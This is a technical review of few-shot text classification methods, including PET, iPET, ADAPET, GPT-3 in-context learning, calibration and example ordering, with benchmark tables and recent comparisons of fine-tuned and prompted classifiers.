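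PET also worked outside English. The x-stance dataset pairs a question about Swiss politics with a comment in German, French or Italian, and the model must decide whether the commenter is in favour. Schick and Schütze used a multilingual version of RoBERTa and two simple templates, with "Yes" and "No" and their German or French counterparts as label words. There are no Italian training examples, so the Italian scores come from models trained on German or French. Scores are given as F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, averaged here over the two classes.

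| Training data | Method | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | Head-based fine-tuning | 43.3 | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| 1,000 examples | PET | 66.4 | 68.7 | 64.7 |
| 4,000 examples | Head-based fine-tuning | 63.2 | 66.7 | 58.7 |
| 4,000 examples | PET | 71.7 | 74.0 | 69.5 |
| Full set for one language | Head-based fine-tuning | 76.6 | 76.0 | 71.0 |
| Full set for one language | PET | 77.9 | 79.0 | 73.6 |

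The full sets contain 33,850 German and 11,790 French examples. Training on all of them left no unlabelled text, so PET relabelled its own training data, and it still scored one to three points above the baseline. Part of that margin may come from averaging many models, which the baseline did not do. More surprisingly, PET was 20 points ahead in German and French with a thousand examples, far more than few-shot learning usually uses, whereas its advantage on AG's News had vanished at that size.

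### Where the gains came from

PET differs from ordinary fine-tuning in using prompts, many models, a word-prediction loss, unlabelled text and a second round of training. Schick and Schütze tested some of these separately, starting with the group of models. With ten labelled examples, accuracy was as follows.

| Version | Yelp | AG's News | Yahoo Questions | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single prompt | 39.6 | 82.1 | 50.2 | 36.4 |
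| Best single prompt | 52.4 | 85.0 | 63.6 | 40.2 |
| All prompts, no final classifier | 51.7 | 87.0 | 62.8 | 40.6 |
| Full PET, equal weights | 52.7 | 87.3 | 63.8 | 42.0 |
| Full PET, weighted by accuracy | 52.9 | 87.5 | 63.8 | 41.8 |

Wording mattered a great deal on Yelp, where the best template beat the worst by almost 13 points even after fine-tuning. It mattered much less on AG's News, where the gap was three points and several templates contain hardly any words. Full PET, which combines the prompts, matched or slightly beat the best single prompt on every task. Nobody could have identified the best prompt without looking at the test set, so combining prompts is useful mainly because it removes the need to guess. Weighting the prompts made no clear difference, and distilling the group into one classifier gained about a point.

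The worst prompt is the more informative test of the fill-in-the-blank format. It scored 39.6% on Yelp and 50.2% on Yahoo Questions, while head-based fine-tuning, which adds a new output layer, scored 21.1% and 10.1%. On MNLI the worst prompt was only two points ahead, and its score was close to guessing.

These single-prompt models were also trained with the word-prediction loss, which the baseline lacked. When Schick and Schütze removed that loss, performance dropped sharply at ten examples. With more labelled data, the loss mattered less and sometimes hurt performance, except on MNLI, where it helped at every training-set size. So some of the advantage at ten examples comes from the extra training on unlabelled text, not the prompt.

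To test how much of PET's advantage came from the unlabelled text, Schick and Schütze continued RoBERTa's pre-training on the same Yelp reviews before fine-tuning it as an ordinary classifier. This improved the baseline, but PET remained clearly better, and PET itself improved when it started from the same further-trained model. The result rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that PET does better only because its model has seen more reviews. They ran this control only on Yelp because the extra pre-training takes so much computation. The control also did not test PET's other use of the unlabelled text, because the baseline was not trained on the 50,000 soft labels.

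### ADAPET: one prompt and no unlabelled text

Restaurant reviews are easy to collect, but some tasks need unlabelled examples that are harder to get. An unlabelled BoolQ example is a question paired with a passage that can answer it, and somebody has to find and check such pairs. Tam and colleagues therefore dropped the unlabelled text and the group of models, and tried to learn more from the labelled examples. Their method, ADAPET, trains one model on one template with two losses.

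One is the whole-vocabulary loss described earlier. The other, label conditioning, fills the blank with an answer, hides up to 10.5% of the words in the input, and has the model predict them. Training raises the probability of the original words if the answer is correct and lowers it if the answer is wrong.

The sentences "Oil prices fall back" and "Oil prices rise" contradict each other, so the correct label word is "no". If "no" fills the blank and "rise" is hidden, the model should predict "rise". If "yes" fills the blank, it should not predict "rise", since a reader would then expect something like "fall". In this way, a single labelled example yields many training signals about how the label word relates to the rest of the text.

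The method assumes that the hidden word fits only the correct answer, but a word like "the" fits either. Tam and colleagues tried hiding only distinctive words, chosen by a standard measure of how specific a word is to a text, but the results got worse, with accuracy on CB falling from 91.1% to 76.8%. They do not explain why this more sensible choice failed.

Adding the parts one at a time, with the first template for each task and 32 labelled examples, gave these scores.

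| Training loss | BoolQ | CB (accuracy / F1) | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET's loss | 77.5 | 75.0 / 72.8 | 57.0 |
| Whole-vocabulary loss | 78.1 | 75.0 / 62.8 | 64.3 |
| With label conditioning on the correct answer only | 75.4 | 83.9 / 80.9 | 72.2 |
| With label conditioning on correct and wrong answers | 79.4 | 91.1 / 88.1 | 75.1 |

Label conditioning made the bigger difference on the two entailment tasks, although 16 points on CB amount to only nine answers. It also made the choice of template matter less on RTE and BoolQ. With PET's loss and one template at a time, accuracy ranged from 53.8% to 67.1% across four templates on RTE, and from 68.4% to 76.9% across six on BoolQ. With ADAPET, the ranges were 74.4% to 76.5% and 78.0% to 80.3%. The effect of wording therefore depends partly on the training method. On COPA, however, the two templates differed more with ADAPET (89% and 77%) than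 with PET's loss (89% and 85%).

On the hidden SuperGLUE test set, with 32 labelled examples per task, ADAPET averaged 76.0, iPET 75.4 and PET 74.0. GPT-3, given its examples in the input, averaged 71.8. ADAPET's 0.6-point lead over iPET is too small to show that it is better, particularly since Tam and colleagues used a single random seed. iPET scored higher on BoolQ, COPA and WSC, and ADAPET on RTE, WiC and MultiRC, which asks whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right. The stronger finding is that ADAPET matched iPET without the roughly 9,000 unlabelled examples per task that iPET used, although it did use the full development set to choose its template and decide when to stop training.

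PET did not seem to gain much from that extra material. On the development set, training with PET's loss and the best single template averaged 74.2, while full PET, which adds a group of models and unlabelled text, averaged 74.1. These additions substitute for the labelled data needed to pick the best template, and on average they bring no further gain when that data is available.

Tam and colleagues kept the prompt template but replaced the layer that scores words with a new layer that judges whether the label word in the text is right. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 57.8% on RTE and from 77.8% to 69.8% on BoolQ, though it rose on CB. This supports the idea that much of the prompt format's value comes from keeping the pre-trained output layer. Two things weaken that evidence. The change also made the model read a label word instead of a mask, and a layer taken from ELECTRA, a model pre-trained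 on a similar judgement, did no better than a random one.

In the other, they continued pre-training on the unlabelled SuperGLUE texts before fine-tuning, much as had been done for Yelp. The ordinary classifier improved on three tasks out of four, but the prompt-based models did much worse. With PET's loss, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 62.9% on BoolQ and from 71.7% to 44.8% on RTE, which is below chance. Tam and colleagues suggest that this extra pre-training harmed the model because it did not include the template. But extra pre-training on Yelp reviews had helped PET, and the description of that pre-training mentions no template either. The two experiments differ in model, amount of text and length of training, so the cause is unclear.

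### PET-style training in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work keeps PET's central step, fine-tuning on label words at a mask, and drops much of the rest of the method. In November 2026 that step was still a strong baseline. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients* (2026) compares ways of building a classifier from 16 labelled examples per class. Averaged over a group of datasets, head-based fine-tuning scored 84.71%, LoRA (which trains a small number of added weights) 86.24% and prompt-based fine-tuning 90.50%. The paper's proposed method, in which a large language model helps write a classifier on top of a frozen network, scored 90.03% without a training run.

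Such methods suit medicine, where only specialists can label the data. *PromptRad* (Lin, Lo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with 110 million parameters to find seven conditions in reports on liver scans. It adds "The radiology report is related to ___." after the report and scores each condition's label word. Because several conditions can occur in one report, it turns each score into a separate probability instead of using a softmax, which would make the classes compete. Where a condition has several names, such as "hcc" and "hepatoma", it uses the highest-scoring one.

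With 32 labelled reports, head-based fine-tuning reached an average F1 of 58.6, compared with 76.6 for an older system of dictionaries and handwritten rules. The prompt-based model scored 83.7 with a handwritten template and 89.2 with one chosen from 100 machine-generated candidates. GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 88.7. With more than 128 labelled reports, the gap between head-based and prompt-based training disappeared. All the reports came from one hospital.

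The results in smaller languages are less encouraging. In *ALPET*, Halitaj and Zubiaga (2025) used PET to find sentences in the Catalan, Basque and Albanian Wikipedias that need a citation. Their templates say that the sentence should be written "with" or "without" a citation, and the model fills in the preposition. They had to rework the Basque templates by hand because a direct translation broke the grammar. With 50 examples per class, PET reached an F1 of about 55 on a task with two equally common classes, where guessing gives about 50. An earlier model needed on average 2.4 to 3.6 times as many examples to match that score. PET levelled off near 60 at 300 examples per class.

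Halitaj and Zubiaga also tested more than a dozen strategies for choosing informative sentences to label. Only a few settings had a strategy that beat random selection in all three languages.

Hossain, Samad and colleagues (August 2026), in *BnBERT-iPET*, applied iPET to a small, four-layer Bengali model before fine-tuning it for tasks such as sorting news. With iPET, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 84.3% on news but fell from 45.5% to 43.7% on recognising emotions. They conclude that iPET had minimal influence on these scores, yet they also describe the model as a few-shot learner. Their experiments cannot settle whether it is one, because the later fine-tuning used the full training sets, with 11,109 articles for the news task. In 2020, iPET helped when labels were scarce, and the benefit shrank as they became plentiful.

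*It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) extends the label-word idea beyond single tasks. It trains a masked language model on many tasks phrased as instructions, hiding only the token that gives the answer, so that the model can handle new tasks without further examples. It limits the answer to one token because a masked model fills all its blanks at once.

A verbalizer can also measure how hard an example is. Before any training, Feng, Liu and Schütze (2025), in *Your Pretrained Model Tells the Difficulty Itself*, put each training text through a template and take the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. The pizza review, with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08, has a gap of 0.84 and counts as easy. Texts with small gaps were the ones the model tended to get wrong. When they trained on full datasets, sorting the examples by difficulty raised or lowered accuracy by about a point.

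With 64 examples, the choice of examples mattered more, at least for BERT. It scored 80.9% on SST-2 after training on 64 random examples, 84.0% on the 64 hardest and 52.3%, barely above chance, on the 64 easiest. RoBERTa's corresponding scores were 89.6%, 90.6% and 88.0%. The difficulty measure needs no labels, so in principle people could use it to choose which texts to label.

On XNLI, an entailment test whose English training pairs come from MNLI, every version scored between 32% and 37% with 64 examples, close to the 33% expected from guessing. In 2020, full PET had reached 55.1% on MNLI with 50 examples and a RoBERTa of the same size. The two experiments differ in their prompts, training settings, and use of unlabelled text and groups of models, so they do not isolate the cause of the gap. They do show that fine-tuning on label words alone is not enough to learn entailment from a few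 dozen examples.

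## Putting the examples into the weights or into the context

PET uses its labelled examples to adjust the model's weights and can then discard them. In-context learning leaves the weights alone and keeps the examples in the input, so the model processes them again for every new text. The prediction is the label with the highest probability after the examples and the text:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

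Here $C$ is the set of labels, and the $k$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ are the labelled examples. A sentiment prompt with two examples might contain "Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative" and "Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive", and end with "Input: Amazing. Sentiment:". The classifier compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word.

Editing a prompt that contains the examples produces a new classifier immediately, and one copy of a model can serve any number of tasks. However, the model must process the examples again for every prediction, and they must fit into the input. GPT-3 accepts at most 2,048 tokens, too few for 32 examples on some SuperGLUE tasks.

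### GPT-3 and a model 785 times smaller

In September 2020, Schick and Schütze compared the two approaches on SuperGLUE. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had 32 labelled examples per task in its input. ALBERT, with 223 million parameters, trained on 32 examples per task with PET or iPET. The best system at the time, an 11-billion-parameter T5, had trained on the full datasets. The table gives test scores. For tasks with two measures, it shows their mean, which is used in the overall average.

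| Task | GPT-3, in context | ALBERT, PET | ALBERT, iPET | T5, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 76.4 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| CB | 63.8 | 73.7 | 84.4 | 95.4 |
| COPA | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 94.8 |
| RTE | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 92.5 |
| WiC | 49.4 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 76.9 |
| WSC | 80.1 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC | 53.0 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 75.7 |
| ReCoRD | 90.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 93.8 |
| Average | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 89.3 |

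PET's 2.2-point lead over GPT-3 comes entirely from CB and WSC, two of the smallest datasets. On the other six tasks, both average 71.7. The result is better described as a tie than a win, but tying a model 785 times larger was remarkable. The 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 averaged 56.2 on the development sets, 18 points below PET.

The comparison uses the same benchmark and number of labelled examples for both models, and Schick and Schütze kept PET's settings from their earlier paper instead of tuning them on a development set. However, the prompts differ, and so do the examples, because GPT-3 used a different set for each test item on most tasks and its sets for the remaining tasks were not available. Schick and Schütze also chose ALBERT because it was the best masked language model on SuperGLUE when trained on the full datasets, so the choice of model depended on thousands of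 labels.

PET also had up to 20,000 unlabelled examples per task, which GPT-3 did not. Schick and Schütze published these with the 32 labelled examples as a dataset called FewGLUE. To measure how much the unlabelled text contributed, they skipped the final classifier and used the group of prompt-trained models directly. The average score on CB, RTE and MultiRC rose from 66.6 to 68.0, so the unlabelled text does not explain PET's score, though iPET cannot run without it. Plain PET uses it to distil the group into a single smaller classifier. For BoolQ, the group has 18 models (three for each of six prompts) and about 4 billion parameters, while the distilled classifier has 223 million.

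All three few-shot systems did about as well as guessing on WiC, so those results don't show which method is better. On every task except COPA, both few-shot methods scored at least three points below full training, and often twenty or more.

### The same model trained and shown the examples

GPT-3 and ALBERT differ in so many ways that comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of updating the weights. Schick and Schütze therefore ran both methods on one model. They used XLNet, a 2019 model, because it accepts longer inputs than ALBERT, which is limited to 512 tokens. XLNet scored 88.7% on CB and 60.4% on RTE when trained with PET on the 32 examples, but 56.3% and 49.5% when given the same examples in its input. They could not test the second method on MultiRC because its 32 examples would take up more than 10,000 tokens.

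This experiment is the cleanest evidence that updating the weights makes better use of a few labels than in-context learning does, but it covers only two tasks and one small model. In-context learning on RTE was no better than guessing, so the experiment may show only that XLNet could not learn in context. It does not show how well GPT-3 would have done if fine-tuned on the same 32 examples.

GPT-3's results suggest that it gained little from additional examples. Going from one example to 32 improved its scores on most tasks only slightly at most model sizes, and lowered some, particularly for the smaller models. Even the largest model did slightly worse on ReCoRD. Training ALBERT with PET brought much larger gains over the untrained model and lowered no task's score. Schick and Schütze measured ALBERT's gains from no examples but GPT-3's from one. Without examples, GPT-3 scored far below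 chance on some tasks, including 0.0% on WiC, so starting there would have made in-context learning look better than it was.

Weight updates alone were not enough, however. Schick and Schütze also trained different models with PET, using the ensemble of prompt-trained models without distillation. The table compares their development-set results with those of two sizes of GPT-3 given examples in context.

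| Model and method | Parameters | CB | RTE | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, PET | 223 million | 83.1 | 74.7 | 57.6 | 71.8 |
| RoBERTa, PET | 355 million | 81.6 | 62.8 | 46.7 | 63.7 |
| GPT-2, PET | 345 million | 73.5 | 47.7 | 34.9 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3, in context | 175 billion | 69.7 | 72.9 | 53.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3, in context | 350 million | 49.7 | 48.4 | 33.9 | 44.0 |

With RoBERTa, a larger model, in place of ALBERT, PET scored eight points lower and fell slightly behind the full GPT-3. GPT-2 and the small GPT-3 are left-to-right models of nearly the same size. GPT-2, which was trained on the examples, scored eight points higher, but all of that lead came from CB. On RTE and MultiRC, training on 32 examples gave GPT-2 no advantage. This may be because GPT-2 reads in one direction and RTE requires comparing two passages, but GPT-2 also learned from different text. Changing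 the base model affected PET's score by more than the gap between PET and GPT-3 that made the 2020 paper famous.

The wording of the prompts also mattered. Training ALBERT on GPT-3's single prompt for each task, instead of PET's own prompts, raised RTE accuracy from 69.8% to 71.8% but lowered the share of MultiRC questions with every answer judged correctly from 37.9% to 25.4%. Training on both sets of prompts gave 74.7% and 39.1%.

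### Why a frozen model depends more on its prompt

When a model's weights are not updated, only the prompt can guide its answers, and small changes to the prompt can greatly change its accuracy. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 four labelled film reviews from SST-2 and varied the choice and order of the reviews. With the 2.7-billion-parameter version, reordering could take accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. In one case with only two examples, accuracy was 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with it last.

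They traced this instability to three biases in the model's predictions. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels that came near its end, and words that are common in ordinary text. The preference for labels near the end was strong enough that, after three positive reviews followed by one negative, the model classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. The preference for common words showed up on DBPedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent topics, where GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". The preference for frequent labels explains why a single example can lower accuracy. On DBPedia, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model kept repeating that example's class.

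Together, the biases mostly shift all predictions in the same direction. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 rated nearly everything positive, but it would have classified 94% of reviews correctly if the threshold for "positive" had been 0.68 instead of 0.5.

Contextual calibration, the correction that Zhao and colleagues propose, estimates the shift without any labels. It puts a meaningless input such as "N/A" where the review would go and records the probability of each label, $\hat{p}_{cf}$. Each real prediction $\hat{p}$ is then divided by these probabilities, and the class with the largest result wins:

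$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{\hat{p}(y)}{\hat{p}_{cf}(y)}$$

With the two-example prompt above, the model scored "N/A" as 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. Suppose it scores a review as 60% positive and 40% negative. Dividing by the "N/A" scores gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the prediction changes from positive to negative. After this correction, a review must score above 61.8% positive to be classified as positive.

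The table shows average accuracy with four examples, before and after the correction.

| Dataset | GPT-3 2.7B, before | GPT-3 2.7B, after | GPT-3 175B, before | GPT-3 175B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 59.1 | 79.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| AG's News | 43.3 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| TREC | 25.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 | 69.7 |
| DBPedia | 61.0 | 66.0 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| CB | 43.5 | 54.2 | 45.2 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 44.0 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 60.4 |

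The correction raised every score in the table, though by less than two points for the largest model on SST-2 and RTE. It also assumes that a text with no content should be equally likely to belong to every class, which is wrong when some classes are rarer. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes later variants, including one that replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's texts.

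Fine-tuning can remove much of this bias. When the model overpredicts a label word, the loss on the labelled examples is high and the updates lower that word's score, a correction that a frozen model doesn't get.

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four SST-2 examples on models from 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Calibration raised the average, but the spread between orders remained wide. Good orders also did not transfer between models. One that scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version, and the rankings of the 24 orders under the 2.7- and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05.

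Larger models helped on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 model averaged 93.9% on SST-2, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But on Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, it averaged 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

Picking the best order normally takes a development set. Lu and colleagues avoided this by having the model generate test texts itself, in the style of the four examples. Bad orders tended to put nearly every text in one class, so they chose orders whose predictions were spread across the classes. If $p^v$ is the share of generated texts that an order assigns to class $v$, its score is the entropy

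$$-\sum_{v} p^v \ln p^v$$

An example order that splits ten texts evenly between two classes scores 0.69, and one that splits them nine to one scores 0.33. On SST-2, choosing high-scoring orders raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%. The best orders in hindsight reached 86.1%. Like calibration, the method relies on the classes being roughly balanced.

These effects persist in more recent models. *Order Matters* (2025) again found that the order of examples has a significant effect and that universally good orders are hard to identify. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tested five large models on 200 AG's News stories with zero to eight examples and found that accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of examples.

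*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested what a model takes from examples in its input by replacing their correct labels with random ones. The experiments used 16 examples per prompt, 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and six models. Each model was tested with two scoring methods, the probability of the label given the text and the probability of the text given the label. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

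Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. Replacing their texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most configurations, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly show what kind of text to expect, which labels are possible and how the two are laid out, and that pairing a particular text with its correct label contributes little.

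That conclusion fits GPT-3's small gain between one example and 32, since a few examples are enough to convey the format and the labels. Min and colleagues likewise found little improvement beyond eight examples. But their evidence that random labels do little harm is limited, because several of the models did little better than guessing on many of the classification datasets and so had little accuracy to lose. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10% on classification when every label was wrong. GPT-3 was tested on only six of the 26 datasets.

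### In-context learning with bidirectional models

Most evidence on in-context learning comes from left-to-right models. GPT-3's developers left out bidirectional models, though they called making them work with few or no examples a promising direction. This is difficult because models trained to fill short gaps do not write long answers, and models like BERT also accept too little text for many examples.

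Patel, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-Shot Learners*, found a way around this with mT5, a multilingual version of T5. They gave the 3.7-billion-parameter model two translated sentence pairs and a new sentence, followed by a gap for its translation. With a single prompt, mT5 translated only the beginning of the sentence, so they kept just the first word of each answer, added it to the prompt and ran the model again until it produced a stop marker. For English to Russian, this raised a score of overlap with human translations from 1.9 to 20.1. Keeping the whole answer each time gave 9.3, because the words after the first were poor.

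Averaged over 182 language pairs, mT5 with two examples matched left-to-right models about twice its size, including a version of GPT-3, with 32 examples. It did better than them on pairs with a less common language and slightly worse on the rest. So the ability to learn from examples in the input does not depend on left-to-right training. However, the method needs a full run of the model for every word, so long outputs take a lot of compute. This matters less for classification, which needs only one word.

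### Small fine-tuned models and large prompted ones in 2025 and 2026

The 2020 comparison was between a small trained model and a large frozen one, and researchers still compare the two approaches using much better models for both. The better choice now depends mainly on how many labels are available, how many texts there are to classify, and whether the class names clearly describe the classes.

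With thousands of labels, small fine-tuned models are usually more accurate than prompted large models, and they are far cheaper to run. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three BERT-family models trained on full datasets with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with and without examples. The table shows the best F1 on each side and the range of costs per million texts.

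| Dataset | Training examples | Best fine-tuned | Best prompted | Cost, fine-tuned | Cost, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| SST-2 | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| AG's News | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| DBPedia | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

These costs cover running the models but not labelling the training data, which can easily be the largest expense. Both prompted models are also old, but newer ones still trail fine-tuned models in some cases. On two datasets in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 with five examples scored 3.7 and 3.3 points below a three-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports that a 110-million-parameter model trained on thousands of texts about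 political conflict beat prompted models thousands of times its size.

Prompted models do best on sentiment classification. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) compared methods on 32 datasets in eight languages and found that prompting without examples did well on sentiment but did worse than trained classifiers on the other tasks. Similarly, *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most large models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment, but most did worse than it on genre and topic, where the classes follow specific guidelines.

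A likely reason is that everyone knows what "positive" means, while a genre scheme has to be learned. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, examined this with typed decision models, a new kind of commercial product that takes a text and a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each. As Šuppa and Kopčan note, this is the same step as PET's label words, but without any training by the user. They replaced the original classifiers in published studies with one such model, Jev, and scored it on 46 test sets.

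With a prompt and no labels, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46. It did so on all eight where that method had not been trained on the study's own labels, but on only four of the other 38. Jev fell short most often because the annotators followed a convention that the class name does not reveal. In one hate-speech dataset, "Incitement to Violence" includes posts that promote hate groups. Jev took the label literally and assigned it to 85 posts, while the annotators assigned it to 150. Jev also failed on all five test sets with more than 300 classes. Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately included many hard cases, so 12 in 46 is not an estimate for tasks in general.

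They then gave several methods the same 500 training labels, plus a validation set, on 13 configurations where Jev had trailed the published method, and measured how much of that gap each one closed. Fine-tuned RoBERTa or DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT) closed a median 59%. Searching for better questions to ask Jev closed 72%, for about $1.66 per search. Training a 27-billion-parameter open model with LoRA closed 97%. With a few hundred labels, it is still best to put them into the weights, but those of a large model rather than a small one.

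Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, measured how many labels a trained model needs to overtake Jev. DeBERTa needed between 100 and 250 on hate speech and between 2,500 and 5,000 on a set of 64 kinds of request to a home assistant. On a similar set with 150 kinds, it did not clearly overtake Jev even with all 14,939 training examples. The hate-speech figure is too low because DeBERTa also used 1,921 labelled development examples to decide when to stop training. On the two request datasets, every system chose from about 20 options that always included the right one, which is easier than choosing from all 64 or 150.

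A four-billion-parameter Qwen model overtook Jev with fewer labels. It needed at most 100 on two of the five datasets and at most 2,500 on all five, though its lead on the 150-class set was marginal. Iqbal and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on a compressed copy of the model, with a cross-entropy loss over only the letters that stood for the options. Restricting the loss this way is PET's central step, and a left-to-right model can use it because the answer comes last.

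PET became known for its results with fewer than about a hundred labelled examples. In that range, the strongest option on many tasks is now a large model with a good prompt and no training. Such models still have the label bias that Zhao and colleagues described. When Iqbal and colleagues tested untrained systems on financial news, the systems' average predictions put 17% to 38% of the probability on the wrong classes. A correction that used no labels reduced Jev's calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) when class frequencies changed, and recalibration on labelled data reduced it much further.

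The cost of prompting varies widely between models. Jev cost a median of $50 per million texts, which is within an order of magnitude of the small fine-tuned models in the table above, although the texts differ. Costs vary more among general-purpose models. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026), 16,425 predictions on 34 political-science tasks cost about $4 with gpt-5.4-nano and $71 with gpt-5.5, but average F1 was only slightly higher with gpt-5.5 (0.660 versus 0.632). *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) attributes the waste to sending one text per request.

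Researchers can also use both routes in turn. Jukić (2025), in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, puts a few labelled examples into a model's input, lets the model label new texts, and trains small added modules on those labels. The trained model consistently outperformed ordinary in-context learning. PET similarly uses its prompt-trained models to label the texts that train its final classifier.

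## How many labelled examples a prompt is worth

Researchers can isolate the effect of the fill-in-the-blank format by training the same model twice on the same examples, once with a prompt and once with a new output layer. Le Scao and Rush (2021) ran this test in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* without PET's unlabelled text, groups of models or final classifier, and expressed the prompt's benefit as an equivalent number of labelled examples.

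### Measuring the gap between two learning curves

Le Scao and Rush fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI and seven SuperGLUE tasks, leaving out ReCoRD because it has no version with a new output layer. For each task, they increased the training set in steps from 10 examples to the full dataset, with four runs per setting and 1,892 runs in total. They took their templates from PET. To give head-based fine-tuning a fair chance, they used a low learning rate and long training, as earlier work on its instability had recommended.

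Plotting accuracy against the number of training examples gives each method a learning curve. The vertical distance between the curves is the difference in accuracy. The horizontal distance is the number of extra examples that head-based fine-tuning needs to catch up, and it changes along the curves. Le Scao and Rush average it over the band of accuracies that both methods reach:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{1}{a_1 - a_0} \int_{a_0}^{a_1} \big( n_H(a) - n_P(a) \big)\, da$$

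Here $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the bottom and top of the band, and $n_H(a)$ and $n_P(a)$ are the numbers of examples the head-based and prompt-based models need to reach accuracy $a$. The integral is the area between the curves.

Suppose head-based fine-tuning reaches 60% accuracy with 250 examples and 80% with 700, while prompt-based fine-tuning needs only 50 and 300 to reach the same accuracies. The curves are 200 examples apart at 60% and 400 apart at 80%. If the gap grows evenly in between, the area between them is 20 points times an average gap of 300 examples, or 6,000. Dividing that area by the 20-point accuracy range gives an average advantage of 300 examples.

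The number of examples a prompt saves varies with training size. In this case, an advantage of 300 means the prompt saves 200 examples at the bottom of the band and 400 at the top. Learning curves flatten as data grows, so a one-point lead can equal thousands of examples on a large dataset.

### The advantage on each task

The table gives the advantage in training examples. A negative number means that the method named second did better.

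| Task | Prompt over new output layer | Same, averaging runs | Prompt over first names | First names over new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 4,526 ± 266 | 150 ± 252 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| BoolQ | 752 ± 46 | 1,139 ± 285 | 299 ± 81 | 453 ± 90 |
| MultiRC | 384 ± 378 | 399 ± 77 | 74 ± 56 | 309 ± 320 |
| COPA | 288 ± 242 | 292 ± 212 | – | – |
| RTE | 282 ± 34 | 72 ± 71 | 404 ± 68 | −122 ± 62 |
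| WSC | 281 ± 137 | −490 ± 402 | – | – |
| CB | 90 ± 2 | 81 ± 2 | 78 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC | −424 ± 74 | 447 ± 190 | −354 ± 166 | −70 ± 160 |

The figures are hard to compare across tasks. CB's 90 examples are nearly half of the 200 available for training, while MNLI's 3,500 are less than 1% of its training set. The MultiRC figure is only a lower bound, because head-based fine-tuning never did better there than always giving the most common answer.

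In every column but the second, Le Scao and Rush used the best of four runs, or the best result from a smaller training size if that was higher. Averaging the runs instead reverses the sign of the advantage on WiC and WSC and cuts it by three quarters on RTE. Some runs fail badly, so an average reflects both how well a method works and how often it fails. The advantage on MNLI and BoolQ remains under both measures. It is much less certain on RTE, and the data do not show which method is better on WiC and WSC.

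They also set aside 50 to 500 labelled examples per SuperGLUE task as a development set, so even the runs with ten training examples relied on more than ten labels.

### First names as label words

A prompt could help because the model already knows the meaning of its label words. To test this, Le Scao and Rush used a null verbalizer, which replaces words such as "yes", "no" and "maybe" with random first names. The template keeps the same question, but nothing in pre-training connects the names with the answers. They could not run this control on COPA and WSC, where the label word is the answer itself.

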